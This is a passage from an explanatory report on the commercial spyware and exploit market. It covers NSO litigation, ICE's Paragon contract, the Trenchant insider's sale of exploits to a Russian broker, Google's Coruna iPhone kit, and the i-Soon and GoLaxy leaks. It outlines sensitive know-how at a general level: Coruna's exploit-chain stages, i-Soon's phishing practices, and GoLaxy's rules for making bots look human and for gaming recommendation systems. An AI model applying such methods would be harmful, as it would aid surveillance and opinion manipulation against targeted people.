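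The United States has already eased sanctions on people connected with another spyware vendor, Intellexa. The Treasury Department sanctioned several of them in 2024, cutting them off from business with Americans, and lifted the sanctions on three in December 2025. Two months later a Greek court convicted one of the three in connection with abuses of Intellexa's Predator spyware in Greece.

### WhatsApp's lawsuit

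WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 for using its service to attack about 1,400 users. Court filings showed that NSO kept using WhatsApp to deliver Pegasus after the suit began. A judge found the company liable in December 2024, and the following May a jury awarded about $167 million in punitive damages. Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, reported that the judge found the award excessive but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. NSO owed about $4.4 million in total, less than the standard price of one European license. The ban threatened its business more than the damages did, and NSO appealed.

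Enforcing the ban has proved difficult. In June 2026 Meta, WhatsApp's owner, asked the court to hold NSO in contempt over new messages with malicious links (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026). *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta relied on testimony from one of its security engineers and withheld the technical markers that it said tied the 23 accounts to NSO.

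In October Judge Phyllis Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). She wrote that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence, which fell short of the "clear and convincing" proof the law requires. She did not find that NSO had obeyed the order. WhatsApp had a reason to limit the detail, since anything it revealed about how it detects NSO would help NSO avoid detection. The lawsuit nevertheless brought out testimony and documents about prices, customers and operations that no export authority had published.

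### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring governments, companies and campaigners together on the issue of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than twenty governments backed a code of practice. They promised to control exports, use the tools lawfully and precisely, oversee their own agencies and be more open. There are no penalties for breaking these promises. Israel, home to NSO and many of its competitors, was not among the first governments to back the code, which limits the code's effect on supply.

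The code could still influence buyers that care about their reputation, and it gives campaigners a standard to cite. So far nobody has shown that it led a government to cancel a purchase or refuse a license.

### American agencies as customers

President Biden signed Executive Order 14093 in March 2023 in response to the discovery that foreign governments were using spyware against American officials. By then, his officials suspected or had confirmed that hackers had targeted at least 50 US government employees overseas. Agencies assess the risk of each product themselves, and the order does not ban all commercial spyware. The FBI had itself tried out Pegasus in 2020 and 2021, and The New York Times reported in 2022 that the Drug Enforcement Administration was using Paragon's Graphite spyware.

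The order's clearest known effect was on Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In September 2024 the agency signed a $2 million no-bid contract with Paragon. The White House ordered a review, and work stopped the next month. Meanwhile the private equity firm AE Industrial Partners bought Paragon and merged it with REDLattice, an American contractor. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) found a former senior CIA official and a former Army chief of staff on the board of a company linked to REDLattice.

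In August 2025 the Trump administration reactivated the Paragon contract. The order had delayed the purchase by about ten months and remained in force, but the new administration took a different view of the vendor. American ownership may have eased worries about foreign control, although Paragon still does its research in Israel.

ICE closed the contract in January 2026. That April its acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress that he had approved the use of spyware by the agency's investigators, but he did not name the product. He said the agency complied with the order. NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026) reported that in May DHS, ICE's parent department, said ICE had no relationship with Paragon or the company that acquired it. That statement leaves open whether ICE can still use Graphite through another supplier or is using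 a different tool. 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* reported that the agency had blacked out almost everything in the records it released.

In a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2026) in July, Senator Gary Peters asked how often ICE had used Graphite against people in the United States and under what authority. The committee's staff had been asking for a briefing since December 2025 and had received no substantive reply.

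In September REDLattice, which owns Paragon, announced plans to list on the Nasdaq stock exchange. The two companies earned $267 million in the year to June, 29% more than the year before (Smalley, 2026, *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*). A listing would force REDLattice to disclose more about its finances, though probably not which agencies use Graphite or against whom.

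### The case for using it

Police have a serious argument for buying these tools. Apps such as WhatsApp encrypt messages so that only the phones at either end can read them, and a traditional wiretap gets almost nothing. Hacking one suspect's phone leaves everyone else's encryption intact, whereas the built-in police access that some officials have asked for would weaken security for all users. Lyons justified ICE's use of spyware by pointing to foreign terrorist organizations that communicate on encrypted platforms, and the agency also cites fentanyl trafficking. Sexton (2023), in *Unregulated Spyware's Threat to National Security*, accepted that spyware could in theory be an essential last resort in the most critical investigations, though the memo is mainly about the dangers of its spread.

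The industry can also fairly object that the public record is one-sided. Google's *Buying Spying* describes the typical targets as journalists, human rights defenders, dissidents and opposition politicians, who are also the people most likely to have their phones examined by Citizen Lab or Amnesty. A drug trafficker who suspects an infection is unlikely to ask for help, and police rarely reveal which tool solved a case. The known abuses therefore prove that misuse occurs in many countries, but they do not prove that most uses are abusive.

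This defense depends on someone independent, usually a judge, checking each use. Maria Villegas Bravo of the American nonprofit Electronic Privacy Information Center told NPR that ICE's letter did not make clear whether its agents obtain warrants before hacking a phone. DHS replied that its methods comply with the Constitution, including the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, but did not say whether ICE had ever asked a judge to approve the use of spyware.

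## The Trenchant theft and the Coruna exploit kit, 2022 to 2026

In 2024 Google could not establish how attackers it linked to Russia had obtained exploits matching those of NSO and Intellexa. An American court case documented one way such tools spread a year later, when Peter Williams, an executive at a firm that makes exploits for Western governments, admitted stealing at least eight of its tools and selling them to a Russian broker. In March 2026 Google described an iPhone exploit kit called Coruna, which had passed from a surveillance vendor's customer to a suspected Russian espionage group and then to Chinese criminals. Some security researchers and reporters think Coruna came from Williams's firm.

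### What Trenchant makes

Trenchant belongs to L3Harris, an American defense contractor, and grew out of two Australian companies that merged in 2018. One of them, Azimuth Security, made the tool that the FBI used in 2016 to unlock an iPhone after a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California. Former Australian intelligence officers helped found the other, Linchpin Labs. Trenchant sells zero-days and other hacking tools to agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Customers can buy a complete tool or single components. On its website, the firm said it built "world-class computer security products", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025).

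Williams, an Australian, once worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, on a team that tested the security of products for classified networks. He joined Linchpin Labs in 2016, moved to Washington in 2023 and became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024. He earned more than $775,000 that year. These details come from *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, an article by Kim Zetter in Zero Day based largely on court documents.

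### "John Taylor" and Operation Zero

In April 2022 Williams opened an anonymous email account under the name John Taylor and contacted Operation Zero, a broker in St. Petersburg. Operation Zero advertises that it resells exploits to customers including the Russian government. Prosecutors said Williams chose it because it paid the highest rates on the open market.

Trenchant kept its code on an "air-gapped" network, which has no internet connection, so hackers couldn't reach it remotely. But Williams worked there and had "super user" access, which let him see everything on the network. He copied tools to a portable hard drive in the Washington and Sydney offices, then moved them to a personal computer, where he removed anything that pointed to himself or Trenchant. He then encrypted the files and sent them to the broker.

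Williams signed a separate contract for each tool, which prosecutors call Items 1 to 8. The published prices are about $240,000 for Item 1, $2 million for Item 2 and $500,000 for Item 8. Since the broker promised him more than $4 million in all, the other five items must have averaged a little over $250,000. The broker paid part of the price once it had checked that an exploit worked, and the rest over time if it kept working. One contract also gave him $10,000 a month for at least three months of support. These terms rewarded him for staying at Trenchant, where he could get the code he needed to repair an exploit after a software update.

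Prosecutors have never said which products the eight tools attack. According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, a court document described Item 2's $2 million price as consistent with a bounty the broker had advertised in September 2023. That month Operation Zero raised its prices for some mobile phone exploits to between $200,000 and $20 million. Item 2 may therefore have been a phone exploit, but a matching price is weak evidence.

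Williams collected only about $1.3 million of the money before the FBI caught him. He told agents that Items 1 and 3 alone were worth about $35 million to Trenchant. Even if he overstated the value of his own products, that is far more than he accepted, probably because Trenchant could sell the same tool to several agencies and would lose all those sales if the exploit became known.

At some point Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, but he kept selling. The simplest explanation for how the broker got the code is that the Russians had resold it.

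### How the FBI caught him

In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company confirmed that a vendor outside the United States was selling a component of one of its products, and it opened an internal inquiry, run by someone Williams supervised. The inquiry concluded that the only compromise of the secure network was by a former employee who had improperly gone online from an air-gapped device.

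In February 2025 Williams suspended a developer by video call, and Trenchant later fired the developer. Colleagues told the developer that the company suspected him of leaking exploits for the Chrome browser. He told TechCrunch that he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to any for Chrome. Prosecutors said Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for his crimes, but the court documents do not address whether Williams deliberately framed anyone.

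The FBI was running its own investigation by then. In June 2025 Williams sold Item 8 and sent the code to the broker a few days before he met agents for a voluntary interview. They asked how someone could have taken the code without setting off alarms, and he described an insider copying it to an external drive, which was what he had done. On August 6 the agents showed him payment receipts, copies of his contracts and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, and he confessed.

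### The penalties

Prosecutors charged Williams with stealing trade secrets, not espionage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025) has one count for the first seven tools and another for the eighth, each with a maximum of ten years in prison. His lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified "commercial products" that Trenchant could sell to anyone without government permission, and that there was no evidence Williams knew or intended that the broker would pass them to the Russian government. The plea agreement states that the software was meant only for the US government and select allies. If both accounts are correct, Trenchant's choice of customers, more than the law, kept its exploits within that group.

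Williams pleaded guilty on October 29, 2025. On February 24, 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, less than the nine years prosecutors wanted. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he also had to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods.

Prosecutors also asked for $35 million in restitution, the amount Williams himself had estimated. Zero Day reported that in May 2026 the court ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, on top of $1.3 million ordered earlier. The companies' evidence about their losses is sealed, so outsiders cannot check what the $10 million represents. Sealing also hides the harm to others. When Williams pleaded guilty, the US attorney in Washington said foreign hackers had likely used the exploits against "numerous unsuspecting victims",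 but the Justice Department's announcements do not identify any.

Williams received a much harsher punishment than the three Project Raven managers, who avoided prison by repaying what they had earned. He had taken files that belonged to someone else, whereas they had mainly sold their own knowledge. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* reported that prosecutors had not accused Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing.

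On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury Department imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and firms. This was the government's first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2023 law that penalizes foreigners involved in serious thefts of American trade secrets. Two of the sanctioned firms operate from the United Arab Emirates, and one of the sanctioned people, Oleg Kucherov, is a suspected member of the Trickbot ransomware gang. A stolen tool could reach criminals through such connections, but the Treasury Department did not allege that this had happened. It said Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026), but did not name the buyer. Sanctions are a weak threat to a broker that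 already looks for customers outside NATO, although they may make it harder for the broker to pay sellers in the West.

### What Coruna does

A week after the sentencing, on March 3, 2026, Google published its findings on Coruna. The kit contains 23 exploits, arranged in five complete chains. Together they cover iPhones running every version of iOS from 13.0 (September 2019) to 17.2.1 (December 2023).

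According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), an attack starts when someone opens a web page with the kit hidden in it. A script checks that the device is a real iPhone and identifies the model and software version. It stops if the user is browsing privately or has turned on Lockdown Mode, Apple's optional high-security setting. Otherwise, it loads the exploits that fit that phone. Each of them defeats one layer of defense:

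| What the exploits do | Number in the kit |
|---|---|
| Gain control of the browser's memory | 5 |
| Get around a check that stops attackers from redirecting a running program | 5 |
| Break out of the "sandbox" that keeps web pages away from the rest of the phone | 2 |
| Attack the kernel, the core of the operating system | 6 |
| Get past protections that remain after the kernel has fallen | 5 |

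The kit installs the attacker's spyware or other program last, and that program is easy to replace. The exploits contain detailed comments in native-level English, so anyone who acquires the kit also gets documentation, just as Hacking Team's exploits came with instructions in 2015.

Apple had already fixed all the flaws by the time Google saw the kit in use. The kit's newest browser exploit uses a flaw that Apple patched on January 22, 2024, more than a year before the first attack in Google's timeline.

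### Three users in one year

| When Google found it | Who used it | Against whom | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of an unnamed surveillance vendor | A few chosen targets | Google captured only parts of one chain |
| Summer 2025 | UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users in one area who visited Ukrainian websites | A hidden frame on many hacked sites, including those of shops and local services |
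| End of 2025 | UNC6691, a criminal group operating from China | Anyone who opened the sites on a vulnerable iPhone | A very large number of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance |

Names beginning with UNC are Google's labels for groups it has not fully identified. The Russian group used the same framework and exploits as the surveillance vendor's customer. Google recovered three of the browser exploits before the group's server went offline, and helped Ukraine's computer emergency team clean the hacked sites.

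The Chinese group instead sought victims' financial information. Its fake sites, one of which imitated a cryptocurrency exchange, urged visitors to come back on an iPhone. The program the group installed read QR codes in the victim's pictures and searched the Notes app for phrases such as "bank account" and the word lists used to recover cryptocurrency wallets. It could load extra modules for 18 wallet and cryptocurrency apps. Its messages were in Chinese, and Google thought an AI model might have written some of them. iVerify, an American company that sells phone security software, called the campaign the first known mass attack on iPhones.

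On one site, the criminals mistakenly installed the kit's debug version, which programmers use for testing, and Google could read the developers' internal names in it, including "Coruna". A group that had only copied the attack from a hacked website would normally have had the disguised version that victims received. The debug version therefore suggests that the kit came from someone with access to the developers' files, through a sale or a leak.

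Google wrote that it was unclear how the kit had spread, but that the pattern suggested "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits". Such a market makes economic sense. An exploit that fails on updated devices is of little use to an intelligence agency that wants one particular person's phone, so its price should fall sharply after a patch. A thief can still use it as long as enough people have old phones, so it may earn criminals money for years. Hacking Team's Flash exploits reached criminals within days because they were free to download. Coruna took longer to spread, but its third known user had the complete kit in working order.

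### Did Coruna come from Trenchant?

Two questions are easy to run together here. One is who wrote Coruna, and the other is whether Williams sold it.

iVerify has been the most definite about who built the kit. Its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) states in one line that the United States built it and in another that this is only "very likely". iVerify co-founder Rocky Cole was more cautious, calling an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). The kit's fluent English is weak evidence of American origin, because developers in several allied countries and at many commercial vendors also write in English. The high quality of the code suggests a well-funded team but doesn't indicate its nationality.

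The best technical evidence is the link to Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that Kaspersky discovered in 2023 on iPhones connected to its own office Wi-Fi. Russian officials blamed the US National Security Agency (NSA). Google had noticed that Coruna and Triangulation exploited two of the same flaws, but the details of both flaws were public by then, and other researchers had written their own exploits for them. Kaspersky at first considered the evidence insufficient, then collected and decrypted the kit itself. Its paper *Coruna* concludes that one of the kit's kernel exploits is an updated version of the one used in Triangulation.

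The updated version of the older exploit checks for iOS 17.2 and for processors that Apple released in the fall of 2023. These checks are useless in that exploit alone, because Apple had fixed the flaws it uses by then. Kaspersky infers that the developers kept all the kernel exploits in one body of source code, added the checks for newer exploits, and recompiled everything. Whoever made Coruna therefore had the source code, not just a copy captured from a hacked phone. Kaspersky does not name the maker, and its finding ties Coruna to the United States only if the Russian accusation about Triangulation is correct.

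The claim that L3Harris made the Coruna exploits rests on reporting, not on published code. *The Coruna exploits are truly exquisite* (2026), from the security podcast Risky Business, said that L3Harris had made them but, it seemed, not Triangulation. This is hard to reconcile with Kaspersky's view that the original developers kept expanding the same framework. Both could be true if two teams had the same source code, perhaps from a common supplier. TechCrunch's Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai, who reported early on the Trenchant leak, discussed a connection between the kit and the leak in an interview with 404 Media. The episode guide labels the part about how Coruna spread "Speculation".

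There is even less evidence that Williams was the source. The dates allow it, since he sold tools from April 2022 and Coruna's newest exploits date from around the end of 2023, but many other thefts or sales would fit the same dates. Operation Zero resold what it bought, so a kit sold to it could have reached a surveillance vendor's customer, a Russian agency and a criminal gang in any order. Williams sold item 8 four months after Google's first capture, so that item cannot explain the capture. Prosecutors count eight "components" while the kit has 23 exploits, but this does not rule him out, because Trenchant also sold tools with many components and one item could have contained several exploits.

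No public court document mentions Coruna. A guilty plea and a Treasury finding establish the theft, the sale to a Russian broker and the resale to someone else. Google based its account of the kit's three users on attacks it observed directly. An American origin is plausible, L3Harris's authorship is somewhat less certain, and Williams's role in the spread of this kit is a guess. Prosecutors could settle much of this by saying publicly what the eight items were, but they have identified them only in sealed court papers.

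### DarkSword

Like Coruna, the iPhone exploit chain DarkSword passed from one group to another. VPN Central's *Coruna iOS kit reuses Triangulation exploit code as mass attacks widen* reported that several groups had used it since at least November 2025. In March 2026 a version leaked on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The earliest users had DarkSword about four months before the leak, so the leak cannot explain how they got it. They may have bought it from the same supplier or from each other, so a second-hand market could explain DarkSword's spread too. Fewer details are public about DarkSword than about Coruna, and VPN Central is a weaker source than Google's own analysis. Still, the two cases together suggest that Coruna's spread was not an isolated case.

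### Do contractors leak more than agencies?

Williams's crime led some activists to ask whether private firms should develop exploits at all. Intelligence agencies, the obvious alternative, have also lost control of their hacking tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published several batches of NSA tools, including EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that became public in 2017. North Korea used it in the WannaCry attack, and hackers linked to Russia used it in NotPetya. Also in 2017, WikiLeaks published a large collection of CIA hacking documents known as Vault 7. A jury later convicted a former CIA programmer, an insider like Williams, of leaking them.

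The NSA lost files in another incident. Kaspersky said it had obtained the source code of an American spying tool in 2014 and deleted it on its chief executive's orders, according to a Reuters report carried by Fortune (2017). Media reports said the tool had ended up with the Russian government, but Kaspersky denied that any third party had seen the code.

These losses did more documented damage than anything known to have come from Trenchant, but the comparison is not entirely fair because a leak on the internet attracts much more attention than a secret sale. The Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks announced what they had, so software makers and their customers could respond. Operation Zero had every reason to stay silent, and a flaw that nobody reports remains unfixed. The Justice Department's announcements about Williams do not mention whether anyone warned the makers of the affected software.

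In *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, Uren (2025) called the theft almost as serious as a leak from a Five Eyes agency. He thought secrets were "arguably" less likely to leak from agencies than from firms, but gave no figures. He mainly argued that governments cannot do without firms. The NSA needs exploits that stay hidden for years and will not lend them to agencies that might expose them in minor cases. The FBI needs evidence quickly and may have to explain its methods in court. Many smaller agencies need similar tools but cannot support a team to build them.

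The known cases show that contractors can lose tools in the same ways as agencies and can also sell them, though they don't show that contractors are more careless. Banning private exploit work would remove the added risk of sale, but it would also leave most police forces without tools and push some developers toward foreign buyers.

Uren expected governments to respond by demanding stricter personnel security. Trenchant already had an air-gapped network and the controls of an established defense contractor, but these failed because one man could copy the firm's most valuable code by himself for three years and then supervise the search for the thief. Requiring a second person's approval to export code would have made the copying harder, and an outside investigator would have kept him from supervising the search.

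## Chinese contractors: the i-Soon and GoLaxy documents

Trenchant sells its exploits to a few agencies in five allied countries. Chinese contractors work in a much more crowded market, where local police, courts and hospitals are customers alongside the intelligence services. Two leaks exposed parts of this market. In February 2024 someone posted internal files from i-Soon, a hacking company. In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University released internal files from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm that sells software for monitoring and steering public opinion.

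### How online criticism became a market

Chinese officials call a wave of online criticism a "public opinion incident". According to Ohlberg, the Communist Party treats one that gets out of control as a failure of government, and this can damage the careers of the officials responsible. By 2009, GoLaxy was selling a system to monitor such incidents. Its advertising used the previous year's Sanlu scandal, over contaminated milk powder, as an example of the crises the system could help clients manage.

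Demand grew after the 2016 directive on responding to public criticism, but no national supplier came to dominate the market. Offices hire many vendors, often local ones, whose products overlap. Many are offshoots of official media such as People's Daily and Xinhua, and Ohlberg thinks some buyers may prefer them because they are close to the central authorities. ChinaFile's *Message Control* describes the advice that another vendor, Warming High Tech, gave its clients during the COVID-19 outbreak.

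Systems such as Army Dog still depend on human commenters. The party has many, including about 20 million part-time volunteers organized through its youth league. Because so many firms offer the same basic service, some try to move upmarket by pitching to the military and the security services.

### What i-Soon sold

i-Soon started in Shanghai in 2010 and did its technical work in Chengdu. The leak consisted of more than 500 files, including product manuals, lists of contracts and targets, and staff chats, which an anonymous user posted on GitHub. According to Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024), an analysis by an American security company, two employees gave interviews to the Associated Press that support the files' authenticity.

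Nobody has established who posted the i-Soon documents. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), John Hultquist of Google's security firm Mandiant suggested a rival intelligence service, an unhappy insider or a competing contractor. The last two are plausible because staff complained in the chats about low pay, and i-Soon was in a court dispute over a software contract with Chengdu 404, another hacking contractor it also did business with.

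The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, made public in March 2025, gives the fullest account of i-Soon's business. Prosecutors allege that the company worked with at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. They allege it charged the equivalent of $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more for analyzing the contents. Recorded Future also found military clients in the leaked files. i-Soon took in tens of millions of dollars in 2021, and its executives expected about $75 million by 2025.

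i-Soon sometimes hacked targets on its own initiative and then offered the stolen data to one bureau after another. After its staff got into email at the New York State Assembly in 2022, they tried to interest several state security offices in a message that members of a religious group banned in China had sent to an Assembly representative. In 2022 and 2023 they gained access to about 200 email addresses at an American religious organization with millions of members. Even at the lowest price, 200 inboxes would have brought in $2 million if customers had wanted them all. Prosecutors say only that at least one agency showed interest in the offer.

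i-Soon could also supply the same goods twice. In February 2017 it gave a police officer data from the email account of a Hong Kong newspaper executive, and in May it gave data from that account to state security. The bureaus sometimes work independently of one another, so a contractor that knows them all can serve several with one break-in.

Under this arrangement the government sometimes receives intelligence on victims it did not choose. In a public notice, the FBI (2025) said that China's use of such companies encourages "indiscriminate" hacking and gives the state "a layer of plausible deniability". The FBI was making a case against a rival government, but an i-Soon manual supports the claim about deniability. The security firm Bishop Fox found that the manual for one platform, probably meant for police hackers, forbade users to put identifying details such as an officer's number on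 its external network.

i-Soon sold tools to bureaus that wanted to do their own hacking, and trained police officers to hack without its help. The tools included a platform for producing phishing emails and cloned websites, a password cracker called "Divine Mathematician", and software for breaking into Gmail, Outlook, Android phones and the main computer systems. The company's phishing rules banned staff from sending emails in batches and required them to chat with a target before sending a link.

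Some of the hacking attempts failed. In 2017 i-Soon sent phishing emails to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and got into none. A man who had already left i-Soon is accused of trying to hack the Commerce Department in 2018. That attempt failed partly because one of the department's agencies used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. i-Soon said in its advertising that its software could sometimes get around this protection, but he may not have had the software.

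### Hijacked Twitter accounts

i-Soon sold software for taking over real people's accounts, rather than for creating fake people as the US Air Force had wanted. Its "Public Opinion Guidance and Control Platform (Overseas)" sent the owner of a Twitter account a phishing link. If the owner fell for it, the customer gained control of the account without the password, even if the owner used multi-factor authentication. Prosecutors do not explain how, but stealing the tokens that keep a user logged in, as the Emirati system Karma did, would have that effect.

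From then on the customer could use the platform to post, delete and forward tweets, comment, and like other people's posts. The platform could also track chosen keywords in tweets and messages. A hijacked account has advantages over a new persona because it already has a history and followers who know the owner, but the owner may notice the hijacking.

Prosecutors say the platform was meant to help customers understand public opinion outside China. That explains the keyword tracking but not the ability to post, and in Chinese official language "guidance" of public opinion means steering it. Still, the indictment gives no example of a customer using a stolen account to spread propaganda, so the evidence establishes only that i-Soon offered the ability to do so.

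i-Soon seems to have adapted one product for several markets. Slides published by OSSIR (2024), a French association of computer security specialists, list the Twitter platform beside a separate system for tracking opinion inside China, and their author thought that the company had probably built its various analysis products on the same engine. The foreign and domestic work overlapped in other ways. In 2017 the police asked i-Soon which internet addresses inside China had visited the website of a New York newspaper critical of the party. i-Soon had already hacked the site and sold them a spreadsheet of the addresses. The newspaper was American, but the people at risk were its readers in China.

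### One supplier, many hacking groups

Security companies usually sort hackers into groups by the tools and servers they use. The i-Soon files show how contractors can make this method less reliable. A manual in the leak contains screenshots of a program for building a "backdoor", malware that gives an intruder lasting remote control of a computer. Recorded Future matched the settings in the screenshots to ShadowPad, a backdoor that it had seen more than thirteen Chinese groups use. One screenshot showed the address of a known ShadowPad control server. A report on test infections contained another address, which had once hosted a domain named after the online nickname of i-Soon's co-founder, Chen Cheng.

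The control program for a second backdoor, the Linux version of Winnti, appears in the i-Soon files under the internal name "TreadStone", the name that American prosecutors had earlier found at Chengdu 404. Recorded Future concluded that i-Soon very likely sold both backdoors to clients.

This fits the "digital quartermaster" that Moran and Koehl suspected behind the Chinese groups using Hacking Team's exploits. A backdoor sold to several bureaus will turn up in attacks that have nothing else in common, and an investigator who relies on it may blame the wrong group. Investigators can also make the opposite mistake. Recorded Future had treated the groups it calls RedHotel, RedAlpha and POISON CARP as separate because their methods differed so much. It now thinks they were probably teams within i-Soon.

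Hacking Team lost control of its code, whereas Chinese contractors seem to have shared tools as part of their business. The ShadowPad users that Recorded Future counted were all Chinese state-sponsored groups, so the tool had spread widely but not clearly beyond the Chinese state. The i-Soon leak did not change that, since the files described the company's tools but apparently did not include working copies.

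The leak helped American prosecutors, who charged eight i-Soon employees, including chief executive Wu Haibo, and two police officers. These ten were among the twelve people named in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*. All twelve were at large at the time, according to Jackson's *DoJ Busts Alleged Global Hacking-for-Hire Network* (2025), so no court had tested the allegations.

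The hacking continued after i-Soon's documents leaked. RedAlpha registered a new domain for stealing passwords on February 27, 2024, nine days later, and RedHotel was setting up servers within the same week. Prosecutors also allege that Chen tried to sell state security officers access to inboxes at South Korea's foreign ministry in late 2022, after leaving i-Soon.

### How GoLaxy's GoPro system works

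A colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a Vanderbilt researcher, a link to the GoLaxy files in April 2025. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* puts them at 399 pages. An employee unhappy about wages and working conditions seems to have leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). The Times had early access, and its reporter was a nonresident fellow of the Vanderbilt institute that held the files, as Vanderbilt University's *VU in the News* (2025) notes. The institute put the documents online a month later, so others can check the interpretation.

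GoLaxy's files include two scripts for presenting its "smart propaganda" system, GoPro. At least one was for leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state research body that the company came out of. Both scripts are undated but refer to Hong Kong's 2020 national security law as recent. The system works in four steps.

The system begins by collecting posts and articles from eight million sources, covering Hong Kong, Taiwan, the United States and India. Every day it groups them by main political event and identifies the people and media involved and the position each takes.

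The next step is to pick targets. In the scripts' example, GoLaxy was monitoring 9.66 million Twitter users, about 180,000 of them in Hong Kong. From these it identified some 3,000 leading participants in the argument over the security law and more than 100 opinion leaders. In the scripts, GoLaxy promises profiles of each target's habits, political leanings and views. The goal in an internal progress note is more modest, which is to record the sex, age, job, location and education of 200,000 Hong Kong users. GoLaxy had to guess which accounts belonged to people in Hong Kong.

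In the third step, writing, the system looks for errors and gaps in a critic's argument, or for disagreements among critics. GoLaxy gave the example of answering Western criticism with Elon Musk's praise of China's handling of the pandemic. Its text software could continue a sentence, suggest source material, produce several paraphrases of a text, and draft longer pieces. The scripts describe all this as help for a human writer.

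The last step is posting. GoLaxy ran a group of automated accounts, or bots, and could order them to post, comment and forward across several platforms at once. Rules from November 2020 show how it tried to make them look human. A bot had to wait ten minutes after each post before doing anything else, and could not repeat a message within four hours. Likes and follows had to be hours apart, partly because the company had too few internet addresses. A separate presentation explains how to "raise" accounts by giving each one the nationality, time zone, interests and politics of an invented person, with online habits to match.

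If each bot posted every ten minutes, 300 bots could publish up to 43,200 posts a day, compared with roughly 2,500 for the 50 operators in the Air Force plan. But the rules let several bots post the same message at the same moment, which is one of the easier signs of coordination to spot.

One research proposal in the files was to avoid some of this work by deceiving the platforms' recommendation systems. Many of these systems show people what users with similar tastes have liked. If an attacker creates fake users who resemble a real audience and has them all like one item, the system may recommend it to the real people. The files contain no sign that GoLaxy carried out the proposal.

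### How much of it was working

Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson wrote in the Times that AI propaganda of this kind was "operational, sophisticated" and already changing how others could manipulate opinion on a large scale. GoLaxy's scripts give some support to the claim that it was operational, since they list the Ministry of State Security, military intelligence, and the office that handles Hong Kong affairs among the bodies already using parts of the technology. Former American officials told the Times that US agencies had information confirming the company's intelligence ties.

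Much else in the files suggests a small operation. The scripts give the number of bots as "several hundred" and describe a gap between the system and what the state needed. GoLaxy had built the system without funding from a state project and was therefore asking for money, which gave it reason to make the results sound good. In its plan for 2021, GoLaxy assigned 23 named people to five lines of work. Only one of those people was responsible for raising accounts, which is necessary for building an audience.

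The clearest evidence of GoLaxy's political work is a report on Taiwan dated December 1, 2023, six weeks before the island's presidential election. It covers 634,448 posts and reactions from one week, analyzes each camp's prospects, and recommends mobilizing an online army to defend the opposition against the charge of selling out Taiwan to China. The report shows that GoLaxy gave advice on manipulating the debate, but not that anyone acted on it. The Times could not tell whether GoPro had ever automatically produced and sent out propaganda. During the pandemic, GoLaxy did use fake Facebook accounts to spread Musk's remarks, apparently with little effect.

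The evidence on Americans concerns monitoring. GoLaxy claimed to hold profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress and more than 2,000 other public figures, and to track about 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. The files do not show how detailed the profiles were. A specification from March 2024 includes a dashboard for that year's US presidential election, with polls, campaign money, swing states and candidates' remarks about China. It lists other parts of the same product as "requirements undecided". Former US officials told the Times they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy influence operation in the United States.

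Ohlberg reports that other researchers examined the fake accounts named in the files and found that they were at an early stage, with no sign yet of sophisticated campaigns. She writes that fully autonomous systems are still mostly in testing and that products that help people post are still the norm. In a planning note on Hong Kong's legislative election, GoLaxy proposed replying to anti-China accounts by "manual work plus algorithms".

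Still, most of the dated files are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before the strongest Chinese language models came out. GoLaxy has since added models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to its public products. GoPro may have improved a great deal, but better writing would not by itself bring more readers. In Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025), Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said it was unclear whether AI increases the impact of influence operations.

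### The company's denial

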